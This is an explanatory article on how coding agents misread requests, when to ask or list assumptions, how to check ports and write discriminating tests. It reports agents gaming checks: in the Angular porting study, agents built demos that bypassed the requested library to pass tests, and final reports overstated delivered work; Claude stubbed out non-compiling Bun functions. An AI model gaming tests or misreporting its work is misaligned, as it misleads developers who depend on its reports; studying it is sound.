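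Following the code isn't always right, since a team may have updated the file because it wants to change the code. Reporting the conflict is useful in either case. If the developer of the two-weapon game asks the agent to "reuse the existing off-hand penalty for damage", the agent should reply that `OFF_HAND_PENALTY` affects the chance to hit, so that the developer can decide what to do.

### A rule for asking

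An agent should ask when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of the question. If p is the chance of choosing the wrong reading, R the time it would take to repair the mistake and Q the time the question takes, the agent should ask if

p × R > Q,

provided that the answer would change the code. Otherwise the question is a waste of time, however uncertain the agent is.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent guesses wrong about thrown daggers. If the mistake goes unnoticed for a while, it could take 60 minutes to find it, fix it and adjust any monsters that were balanced around the wrong damage. Answering a question takes the developer 2 minutes. Guessing loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With these figures, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2 / 60, or about 3%.

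By contrast, there may be a 50% chance that the developer would prefer a different name for a variable. Changing it takes a minute, so guessing wastes half a minute on average, and the agent should just pick a name. And if the game only lets characters throw from the main hand, the agent can find that out by reading the code and doesn't need to ask about off-hand throws.

Repair time has to include the work done before somebody notices the mistake. An agent might need only two minutes to rewrite a function, but by the time somebody notices the mistake, other work may depend on that function. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, mainly because later work was built on mistakes they hadn't noticed. A single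 outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the loss. Questions are therefore most valuable early in a long job. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came out in the first quarter of the conversation.

The agents in Ji and colleagues' tests behaved as if R were always the same. Under the rule, they should have asked much more often when a mistake could do more damage. For a deletion that would take 100 hours to repair, even a 1% chance of choosing the wrong target adds an hour of repair work on average.

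The hardest number to estimate is p, because an agent that hasn't noticed a second reading will set it to zero. Comparing several independently written programs can reveal some of the readings it missed. The developer can also list subjects on which the agent must always ask, whatever its estimate, such as deleting data, changing the format of saved games or altering a rule that players will notice.

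### The case against many questions

Every question interrupts somebody, and a two-minute question can hold up the work for an hour if the developer has gone to lunch. In Inguglia's experiment, Codex received a document with seven steps to carry out and began by unnecessarily asking whether to carry them out, summarize them or look for technical problems.

People who get many questions also tend to answer them carelessly, and a careless answer is worse than none, because the agent will treat it as part of the specification. Some questions can't be answered in advance. The developer may not know whether half Strength makes thrown daggers too weak until they have played with it. In that case, they will learn more from a quick draft that is easy to undo than from a question.

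These are good reasons for an agent to search the code first, collect the remaining questions and ask the important ones together. The agent should still state what it assumed about the rest, because a line such as "thrown weapons keep the full bonus" takes only a few seconds to read and doesn't hold up the work.

### Listing assumptions for approval

Wu's tool, also called AssumptionMiner, produces a list of this kind. After a model has written some code, the tool prompts the model to list every design decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. The tool links each decision to the lines that depend on it. The developer confirms or changes the entries, and the tool rewrites only the affected lines.

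The lists are incomplete. Wu scored them with F1, which combines the share of listed assumptions that are correct with the share of known assumptions that are listed, and has a maximum of 1. A combination of open models scored 0.816. Under a stricter standard, which required each entry to describe the same decision as the reference answer, the best setup scored 0.66. The code may therefore contain guesses even when the list is empty. The tool also has trouble when changing one decision affects others.

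AssumptionMiner makes its list of assumptions from finished code, so the list shows what the model actually did. For a large change, it takes less effort to ask for a list before the coding starts and then compare it with the result.

This example uses invented numbers to show when listing assumptions is better than asking a question. Suppose reading each entry takes half a minute, and the developer spots four out of five wrong assumptions and corrects each in 5 minutes. Those the developer misses take 60 minutes each, as before. If an assumption has probability p of being wrong, listing it takes 0.5 + p × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60) = 0.5 + 16p minutes on average.

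| Chance of a wrong guess | Ask | List the assumption | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 min | 5.3 min | 18 min |
| 5% | 2 min | 1.3 min | 3 min |
| 1% | 2 min | 0.7 min | 0.6 min |

With these figures, asking is best above about 9%, silence is best below about 1%, and a list is best in between. The result depends heavily on whether the developer reads the entries. If they approve everything without looking, the list takes half a minute longer than silence and prevents no errors. The list should therefore be short, start with the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong, and give the alternative for each.

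For the change to combat, the agent could send this message before it edits anything:

> Should a dagger thrown from the off hand keep the full Strength bonus, or get half like a strike? With a bonus of 4, it now does 7.5 damage, and half the bonus would make that 5.5. Unless you object, I will also make two other changes. I will show damage with one decimal place in the combat log, because rule R2 forbids rounding. The alternative is to round only the number on the screen. I will also apply the new rule to monsters that hold two weapons, because they use the same combat code. The alternative is to leave their damage as it is.

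The developer answers that throws should keep the full bonus, and notices that the second assumption would make several monsters weaker than intended. The answer about throws becomes rule R5 in the table, with an expected damage of 7.5 for a thrown dagger. The exception for monsters becomes R6.

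## Porting when the old program is the specification

The developer of the two-weapon game now wants people to play it in a browser, so the Python code has to be ported to JavaScript. A port like this seems to leave nothing to misread, because the agent can run the old game instead of interpreting a written description. For example, it can run the game to find that the dagger does 1.5 damage with a Strength penalty of −2.

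Agents still get ports wrong, because somebody has to decide what "the same behaviour" means. Let O be whatever the developer or the agent observes about a run, such as the text on the screen. Let X be the set of inputs that matter, and D the inputs for which the new program is supposed to behave differently. The port is correct if

O(new(x)) = O(old(x)) for every x in X that is not in D.

The old program shows what output each input produces, but not which parts of the output the port must match, which inputs to test, or which behaviors to change. Suppose an agent is porting a game. If it compares only total damage, it can't detect that two weapons have been swapped. If it never tests a character with a single weapon, it has tested too few kinds of input. And if the old game lets a character throw the same dagger twice, the code doesn't show whether this is a bug or a trick that players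 enjoy, so the agent can't tell whether the port should keep it. The agent also can't try every input, so it has to decide when it has compared enough.

### A React table rebuilt in Angular

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to port a React data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, to Angular, another framework for building web pages. The agents could read all of the old code, and the task description told them to follow it wherever the description was unclear. The description also asked for a library of components that other developers could use in their own applications.

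The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers scored their work with 222 differential tests. Each test operates the table in a browser and checks that one behaviour matches the original, for example that clicking a column header sorts the rows. The original table passes all 222.

Each agent did the whole task three times under each of three conditions:

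- No tests: the agent never saw the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards.
- Tests with a warning: the agent could run the tests whenever it liked, but its instructions said to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- Tests without the warning: the instructions told the agent to run the tests, fix what failed, and finish once they passed and it had covered what the task required.

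Even with access, the agent saw only the tests' names and results, not their code.

| Condition | Agent | Scores out of 222 | Features missing from the library or unused by the demo (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
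| Tests without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They had a complete specification but stopped early. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes in these runs, compared with 65 to 221 minutes when it had the tests. It checked its work with unit tests, which run small pieces of code separately and can't show what happens when somebody clicks on the table. In one run it considered trying the table in an automated browser but decided the unit tests were enough, and that version failed 33 of the hidden tests.

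When the agents had access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other, GPT never ran the tests, finished in about nine minutes and scored 161. In 7 of the 11 high-scoring runs, however, part of the requested library was missing or unused. The tests need a web page with a table, so the agents also wrote a demo application. The demo should have used the library's sorting code, for instance, but it often contained its own. The tests still passed because they only operate the demo.

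Ma and colleagues checked four features for this: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The 12 runs with access to the tests produced 48 such features. For 12 of these, the library had its own version that the demo didn't use, and for another 8 it had no working version. The researchers confirmed that the library versions were unused by replacing them with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT run, column resizing still passed all 29 of its tests, while in a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

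The agents gave no hint of the problem in their final reports. In one run, GPT reported that it had delivered "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing", but it had put all the code in a single 1,758-line file and built no library. Even the runs that produced a sound library left out other work. Claude wrote unit tests and a manifest for publishing the library in all three runs without the hidden tests, but in none of the six runs with them.

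The old table defined how the new one should behave, but not what form the code should take. The requirement for a library appeared only in the written request, and no test checked for it. Because the request was clear, the failure is closer to ignoring an instruction than to misreading one. In another run, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it had started to treat the tests as the task.

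The study covered only two agents and one task, with three runs per condition. Claude left library features missing or unused in two of three runs without the warning and in none with it, but with so few runs this could be chance. The warning clearly didn't protect GPT. The scores without tests are also slightly uncertain, because those libraries came without demos and the researchers had to write one for each, which they estimate could have shifted a score by 1 to 8 tests. The study shows that a near-perfect score can hide a missing deliverable, but not how often this happens in other ports.

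### Two card games rebuilt from descriptions

Sometimes the agent can't read or run the old program at all. In March, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, published a researcher's note on such a case. The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 rebuild two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as simple text versions. The games' source code isn't public, but fans have documented both in great detail. The agent had internet access and a written specification that the researcher had drafted with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT.

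The researcher played each version for about two hours and was surprised to find both mostly playable. Matching that quality by hand would have taken the researcher an estimated two to eight weeks per game, while the agent's runs cost about $20 and $6. But many details were wrong. In Slay the Spire, the cards Headbutt and Flame Barrier had slightly wrong effects, slimes split at the wrong moment, and the shop let the player remove two cards per visit instead of one. Floor numbers started at 0 instead of 1, and some of the bonuses offered at the start of a game don't exist in the original.

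One of the Balatro mistakes looks like a misread rule. An item called the Telescope should guarantee that a certain kind of card pack contains the card for the player's most-played hand. In the rebuilt game, every card in the pack was that card. A loosely worded description could have led an agent to make this mistake, but the note doesn't give the cause of this error or most of the others, so it's unclear how many were specification errors rather than ordinary bugs.

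The researcher took the blame for some of the faults. Players couldn't look at their full deck during a round, mostly because the specification hadn't asked for that. Balatro also rewards players for skipping a round, but the specification left out the rewards, so skipping did nothing. An agent that could run the original game might have noticed both omissions. The first attempt at Balatro had such an awkward interface that the researcher wrote a clearer description of it and started again.

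In July, the researcher examined the Slay the Spire version more closely and found moderate problems that two hours of play had not revealed. Most take a long time to surface or need an experienced player to notice them. The researcher's general impression is that agents' work often looks good at first and then "worse and worse upon deeper examination", whereas a person's work gives a more informative first impression. This is one researcher's view in an informal note, but it would fit the limits of a two-hour play test, in which the player sees only a small part of the game's behavior and has to remember what the original would have done.

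The agent could have checked more, since the two runs used only 26 million and 4.4 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from a budget of 60 million. As in the Angular runs without tests, the agent stopped when its own checks gave it no reason to continue.

### Ports with stronger checks

Agents have also completed much larger ports with far fewer known errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from about 535,000 lines of the language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at a time, and Sumner merged it into the project after 11 days. The work cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. He says that Claude Code has run on the port since June. Willison (2026) provides some outside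 evidence for this, having found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run against the finished program, so the same tests worked for the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after all of them passed on every platform, and he confirmed that no test had been skipped or deleted. He also had at least two other copies of Claude look for mistakes in each change. One of the agents' mistakes before the merge came from misreading a request. When Sumner asked for every part of the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders, which would have compiled but failed the tests.

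The port still caused 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, `assert(f())` always runs `f`. In Rust, `debug_assert!(f())` runs `f` only in debug builds, and the compiler removes the whole line from release builds. One such line in Bun called a function that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in debug builds but failed in some cases in the release builds that users run.

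In another regression, the new code crashed when Bun read a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes. The old code had ignored the last byte, and Sumner restored that behavior. In a third case, the agent had set a size limit to 64 as a placeholder, although the old value was 2,048. Large projects ran into the lower limit, which also exposed an old mistake that the agent had copied from the Zig code.

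*An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn* is a smaller example with a very direct comparison between old and new.

In a 2026 blog post, a developer describes having Claude Code translate about 2,000 lines of assembly, a low-level language specific to each kind of processor, from ARM chips to Intel and AMD chips. The code imitates Uxn, an imaginary processor with 256 instructions. The translation took a few hours and cost about $29.

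The agent's code had to pass three checks, and each one caught errors that the previous one had missed. The code first had to compile, then pass unit tests for the instructions, and finally pass testing with a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of random inputs. Each input was a small Uxn program, which the fuzzer ran on both the new code and an older Rust version to compare the results. The developer accepted the port after the fuzzer ran for 60 seconds without finding a difference.

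Comparing results can miss bugs that don't change the result. While tidying up the agent's code by hand, the developer introduced a bug that wrote a zero to the wrong place in memory. The right place already contained a zero, so both versions ended up with the same result, and the wrong write was outside O in the formula. The fuzzer caught the bug only because a separate memory checker crashed, and it then ran for hours without triggering the bug again.

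*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organization Epoch AI developed with METR, tests ports of this kind on 25 command-line programs. The agent can't read the old program's code, but it can run the program with any input, and it has the documentation and some example tests. Its version must print exactly the same text as the original. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, because it expects that an agent with all of them could store the right answers in a table.

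Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of the programs, a toolkit for biologists called gotree with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one for a rarely used command that edits dates. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the benchmark was new, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks. The programs are open source, so the models may have memorized parts of them in training. Text output is also unusually easy to compare, and the benchmark doesn't check how the new code is organized.

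A port with weak checks went less smoothly. In *A Case Study in Re-engineering and Porting a Legacy Codebase*, Gaudl describes moving a game design tool from Apple's Swift language to C# and the Godot game engine. He worked with ChatGPT-5.2 in a chat window, uploading the old code as a compressed file. The project had no unit tests, and in at least one session the model had no way to compile its code. Gaudl had to find the errors himself, and things that had already worked kept breaking, such as an interface that moved off the screen. He did end up with a working port. He found it hardest to keep the old data, the code that converted it, the new game and its interface consistent with each other.

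| Project | Main checks | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Angular table, agent used the tests | 222 browser tests | Library features missing or unused in 7 of 11 runs |
| Slay the Spire and Balatro | About two hours of play each | Wrong and missing rules, with more found later |
| Bun | Compiler, about 1.4 million checks on Linux, reviewing agents | 19 known regressions |
| Uxn | Compiler, unit tests, random programs run on two versions | Clumsy code, but no wrong results reported in the agent's version |
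| gotree | Example tests, and the old program to run | 1 of 2,001 tests |
| Game-design tool | Mostly the developer's own testing | Repeated compile errors and regressions |

This comparison can't prove that better checks caused the better results, because the projects also differ in model, budget and difficulty, and people are more likely to write about a port that worked. But the uxn and Bun accounts describe specific errors that a check caught before anybody used the program, which is more direct evidence that the checks helped.

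### Porting the two-weapon game

The developer could start the port with these instructions:

> Port the game in `old/` to JavaScript in `new/`. Do not edit `old/`.
>
> 1. Before writing new code, write a script that runs the old game and saves its results for a range of characters. Save each weapon's damage under the weapon's name.
> 2. List what each important name and data structure in the old code will become in the new code, and any operation that behaves differently in JavaScript.
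> 3. Port one file at a time. After each file, compare the new results with the saved ones.
> 4. When everything runs, compare the two versions on randomly generated characters too.
> 5. Report every difference, including any that you think are harmless.

The recording has to come first because a later change to the old game, even an accidental one, would also change the expected results. Python and JavaScript generate the random numbers for dice rolls differently, so the same attack could do 6 damage in one version and 2 in the other even if the port is correct. The script can save the dice rolls along with the results and feed the same rolls to the new version.

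Suppose the agent skips the recording. For the browser version it builds an inventory screen that shows the main weapon first, and it puts the list in the same order. Then it translates the damage function line by line:

```javascript
const weapons = [sword, dagger];        // the old game has [dagger, sword]

function averageDamage(index, strengthBonus) {
  if (index === 0 && weapons.length === 2 && strengthBonus > 0) {
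    strengthBonus = strengthBonus / 2;  // off-hand weapon
  }
  return weapons[index].average + strengthBonus;
}
```

The function is a faithful translation, but the hands have swapped. Index 0 is now the sword, so the sword loses half its bonus. The code for attacking with both weapons has the same problem, because it applies the off-hand penalty to `weapons[0]`. Whether a recording reveals the error depends on what the developer saved:

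| Saved result | Old game | New game | Reveals the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagger, Strength bonus of 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Dagger, Strength penalty of −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Dagger held alone, bonus of 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | No |
| Both weapons together, bonus of 4 | 14.0 | 14.0 | No |
| Dagger with the sword, bonus of 4 | 5.5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Sword with the dagger, bonus of 4 | 8.5 | 6.5 | Yes |

Four of these six results are the same in both games. The swap shows up only if the character holds two weapons and has a Strength bonus, and the recording lists the weapons separately.

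It should also list the weapons by name instead of by position. If the agent had reordered the list and adjusted the function correctly, the weapon at index 0 would do 8.5 damage in the new game and 5.5 in the old one. A comparison by position would then report an error even though the code was correct.

#### Mapping names and operations

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig to Rust, and the agents then worked from the resulting guide. A guide for the two-weapon game can be much shorter:

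| Old game | New game | Note |
|---|---|---|
| `weapons[0]`, two weapons held | `weapons[0]` | Off hand. Keep the old order |
| `weapons[1]` | `weapons[1]` | Main hand |
| `round(x)` | A new function, `roundLikePython(x)` | `Math.round` treats halves differently |

The last row is the same kind of trap as the assertion in Bun. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 8.5 becomes 8, but JavaScript's `Math.round` gives 9. If the character screen shows whole numbers, a direct translation would change the sword's damage from 8 to 9. The dagger's 5.5 becomes 6 in both languages, so a developer who checked only the dagger would miss the change.

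If the agent redesigns the data during the port, the two versions become harder to compare line by line. Named fields such as `mainHand` and `offHand` would be safer than positions in a list, but the developer may want to wait until after the port to introduce them. Sumner had the Rust code imitate the Zig code as closely as possible and left most of the redesign for later. This also let anyone who knew the old code read the new code.

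#### Working in pieces

Sumner tried the whole process on three files before he ran the agents on all 1,448. A mistake in the guide would have spread to every file that followed it, so finding one in the trial saves a lot of repair. The uxn developer had to tell the agent to fix one instruction at a time because it kept trying to fix every failing test with one big plan.

The old and new versions don't have to run as a single program during the port. Sumner decided against that because it requires temporary code to connect the two halves, which somebody has to remove later. For a game of a few files, the agent can port the damage rules first and compare them with the recording, then move on to combat and the inventory.

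#### Comparing on generated inputs

A recording contains only the cases somebody thought of, and testing with random characters can reveal others. If a fraction q of the generated characters would reveal an error, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For an error that affects one character in 1,000, a run of 1,000 characters has a 37% chance of missing it, and a run of 3,000, which a computer can finish in seconds, has a 5% chance.

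How the script generates characters matters more than how many it generates. If it never gives anyone two weapons, q is zero for the swapped hands, and no number of characters will reveal the swap. The developer should therefore ask the agent how often each rule in the table came up during the comparison.

The developer can also keep about a third of the saved results where the agent can't read them, as in MirrorCode, and compare the port against them only at the end. To check that the new function is in use, they can temporarily make it return 0. If the comparison still passes, the damage on the screen comes from somewhere else, as it did in many of the Angular demos.

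#### Listing deliberate differences

Some differences from the old program are improvements. One of Bun's tests expected an error message when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the old version ran out of memory for tracking them. The Rust version needed less of that memory, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. An agent that had to make every test pass might have added an artificial limit to restore the error.

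The developer of the two-weapon game should therefore keep a list of the differences they have approved, each with the exact input and both results. For example, "an attack without a weapon crashes the old game and does 0 damage in the new one" is narrow enough for the script to check. An entry such as "damage may differ slightly" would also cover the swapped hands. Any quirk not on the list should stay until the developer decides about it, since players may depend on it.

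A recording shows what the old game did, which is not always what the developer wanted. If the developer had recorded the game while it still contained the agent's first version of the Strength rule, the saved results would give the sword 6.5 damage and the dagger 7.5. A port that matched them perfectly would repeat the original misreading in the browser. Before the port begins, the developer should compare a few of the saved results with the numbers they worked out by hand for the rule table.

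## Checking the result with tests and formal statements

Suppose the developer of the two-weapon game had asked for a test along with the very first version of the Strength rule. The agent reads "the second weapon" as index 1 and writes this:

```python
def test_second_weapon_gets_half_strength():
    assert average_damage(1, 4) == 6.5
```

Index 1 is the sword, which should do 8.5 damage. The test passes anyway because the code contains the same mistake. The test also looks like good evidence because its name repeats the developer's request almost word for word. If somebody later corrects the function, the test will fail, and an agent told to make every test pass may put the mistake back.

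A test can reveal that an agent misread the specification only if the test's expected value comes from a source other than that agent, such as the developer or a design note. A second agent could write the tests from the written rules.

### Tests that copy the code

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents turn written requirements into checks, using 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. For each one, an agent received the requirement, the project and code that was supposed to meet the requirement. The agent didn't know whether the code was correct and was instructed to treat the written requirement as the standard. It then wrote test inputs and checks for the results.

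The researchers ran the checks on the project's original code, on a version that broke the requirement, and on at least one other version that still met it. Good checks reject only the broken version. Claude Opus 5 wrote the broken versions, and the researchers kept only those that the project's own tests had missed, so these bugs are harder to catch than typical ones.

When the agents saw the correct code, they got everything right in 45% to 63% of the tasks, missed the broken version in 18% to 35%, and rejected a correct version in 15% to 27%. The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks, showing the agents the broken code instead. In the table, the first number is the result with the correct code and the second is the result with the broken code.

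| Agent | Rejected the broken version | Rejected the original code | Got everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

Claude Opus 5 failed to reject the broken code in two thirds of the tasks, even though it was given the correct requirement. When its checks rejected the code, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong, as did GLM-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek treated a rejection as an error in the code, so they caught most violations. But their checks also included conditions that weren't in the requirement, so they often rejected the original code.

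These agents were checking code that somebody else had written, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent tests its own work. An agent that has already settled on a reading of the requirement seems unlikely to do better. The requirements were also fairly clear, because the researchers dropped any task where two models disagreed about whether the broken version violated the rule. If a requirement contains an ambiguous phrase like "the second weapon", the agent could misread the requirement as well as copy the code.

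### Tests written without the code

A developer could ask an agent to write tests before it sees the code, so that it can't copy the code. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tried this with 165 command-line programs in *TestSuiteBench*. Agents wrote a full set of tests for each program from a detailed description, typically about 5,600 words long. The researchers ran these tests on the real program and on an average of 74 mutants, which are copies of the program that each have one deliberate fault that breaks a single requirement. The same models also wrote their own versions of the programs from the descriptions.

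| Model | Tests that were correct | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Most of the tests were correct but covered too few cases. For example, one program searches code for a pattern and accepts several files at once. A mutant ignored the second file, and GPT-5.6 Sol's test missed the fault because it supplied only one file. A test of the Strength rule on a character with a single weapon would have the same weakness.

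Other tests tried the right case but checked too little of the result. For example, one command should produce a script for a particular command shell, but a mutant produced a script for a different shell. Claude Opus 5's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the real program, 98.4% of its tests were correct, but they still caught only 38.1% of the mutants, so uncertainty about the description doesn't explain these gaps. Combining the tests of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini helped a little, catching 59% of the mutants compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone.

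The scores don't measure what share of ordinary bugs these tests would catch. The researchers designed each mutant to break as little as possible, and a real bug often breaks more. But their descriptions were much more detailed than most documentation. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants with the researchers' descriptions and 4.0% with the developers' documentation.

### Independent programs that fail together

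N-version programming is an older way to check programs without working out the right answers by hand. Several people write the same program independently, and a computer compares the results. Some engineers argued that if two versions agreed on a large number of inputs, nobody would need to check those outputs separately. This works only if the versions rarely produce the same wrong output.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a 1984 experiment that tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results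 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the failures were independent and version i failed with probability p_i, the chance that no version would fail on a given input would be

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one would fail is

P₁ = P₀ × Σ p_i / (1 − p_i).

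The chance of two or more failures is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates Knight and Leveson measured, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. Two or more versions actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed together on two of them.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

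Knight and Leveson didn't think their specification had caused these mistakes, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it. People can therefore make the same mistake even when the requirements are clear, and unclear wording gives them another way to do so. But the experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming also attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misrepresenting it.

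N-version programming used to be expensive because somebody had to pay for every version. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are trying it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. The risk is that the versions share an error, as the six rate limiters from the UT Austin course did when they all accepted a request they should have rejected. An agent's code and the tests it writes for that code are probably even less independent.

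### Writing a discriminating test

A developer may not need many tests to catch a misreading, but at least one has to give different results under the two readings. In the two-weapon game, a test of the total damage can never do this. Let m be the main weapon's average damage, o the off-hand weapon's, and S a positive Strength bonus. The totals are

- intended rule: (m + S) + (o + S/2) = m + o + 1.5S
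- agent's rule: (m + S/2) + (o + S) = m + o + 1.5S.

They are equal for every pair of weapons and every positive bonus, so running the test on a thousand characters wouldn't help. The test has to look at one weapon by itself:

```python
def test_total_damage():
    total = average_damage(0, 4) + average_damage(1, 4)
    assert total == 14.0        # passes: 8.5 + 5.5 or 6.5 + 7.5

def test_sword_damage():
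    index = weapons.index(sword)
    assert average_damage(index, 4) == 8.5    # fails: the agent's code gives 6.5
```

The second test finds the sword by name, so a wrong index can't get into it.

The developer can use the same approach for any doubtful phrase:

1. Have the agent write down two readings of the request.
2. Find an input on which they give different results.
3. Decide what the result should be, without looking at what the program does.
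4. Save the input and the result as a test.

For example, the developer now asks for critical hits that "do double damage". The agent could double only the weapon's damage, or it could double the Strength bonus as well.

| Attack | Double the weapon's damage only | Double everything | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword, Strength bonus of 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | No |
| Sword, bonus of 4 | 4.5 × 2 + 4 = 13.0 | (4.5 + 4) × 2 = 17.0 | Yes |
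| Dagger in the off hand, bonus of 4 | 3.5 × 2 + 2 = 9.0 | (3.5 + 2) × 2 = 11.0 | Yes |

The agent shows the developer the second row and asks which number is right. The developer chooses 13.0, because 17.0 would kill most monsters in one hit. This choice becomes rule R7, with the sword's 13.0 as its test.

The developer has to supply the number because the agent would calculate it from whichever reading it had already chosen. The agent can help with the second step. If it can't think of an input for which the readings give different results, it can write both versions and run them on random characters, much like a differential test in a port. If the readings give the same result for every input, the developer doesn't need to choose between them.

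*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a tool called TiCoder that automates part of this. A model writes several programs and tests from one request, and TiCoder picks tests on which the programs give different results. The developer answers yes, no or undefined to each test, and the tool discards the programs that don't fit the answer. In one example, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder shows the developer a test in which the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The developer answers no, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates.

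In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped develop the tool. TiCoder also can't reveal an interpretation that none of the programs followed. In Jia and colleagues' network task, all 20 programs made the same mistake, so comparing them would have raised no question. The developer should therefore also ask the agent what else an important phrase could mean.

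### Tests that demand unstated details

Tests can also reject code that does everything the developer asked for. Suppose an agent writes a test that requires the combat log to contain exactly "Dagger: 5.5 damage". A version of the code that prints "Dagger deals 5.5 damage" follows every rule in the table but fails the test, because the agent turned an accidental choice of words into a requirement.

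Benchmarks have the same problem on a large scale. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use hidden tests to check an agent's code, and most of these tests come from the project's original change. Those tests may depend on details that the original programmer chose but the task description leaves out.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

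- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the description. A correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

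The percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3, so the share in the whole benchmark may be much lower. 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If passing these tasks requires the missing details, an agent without them could score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

The training data of some models apparently included the details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 used information from its training data that a later version of the same software had added this parameter. A higher score on such tasks can reflect more memorization of the benchmark rather than better programming.

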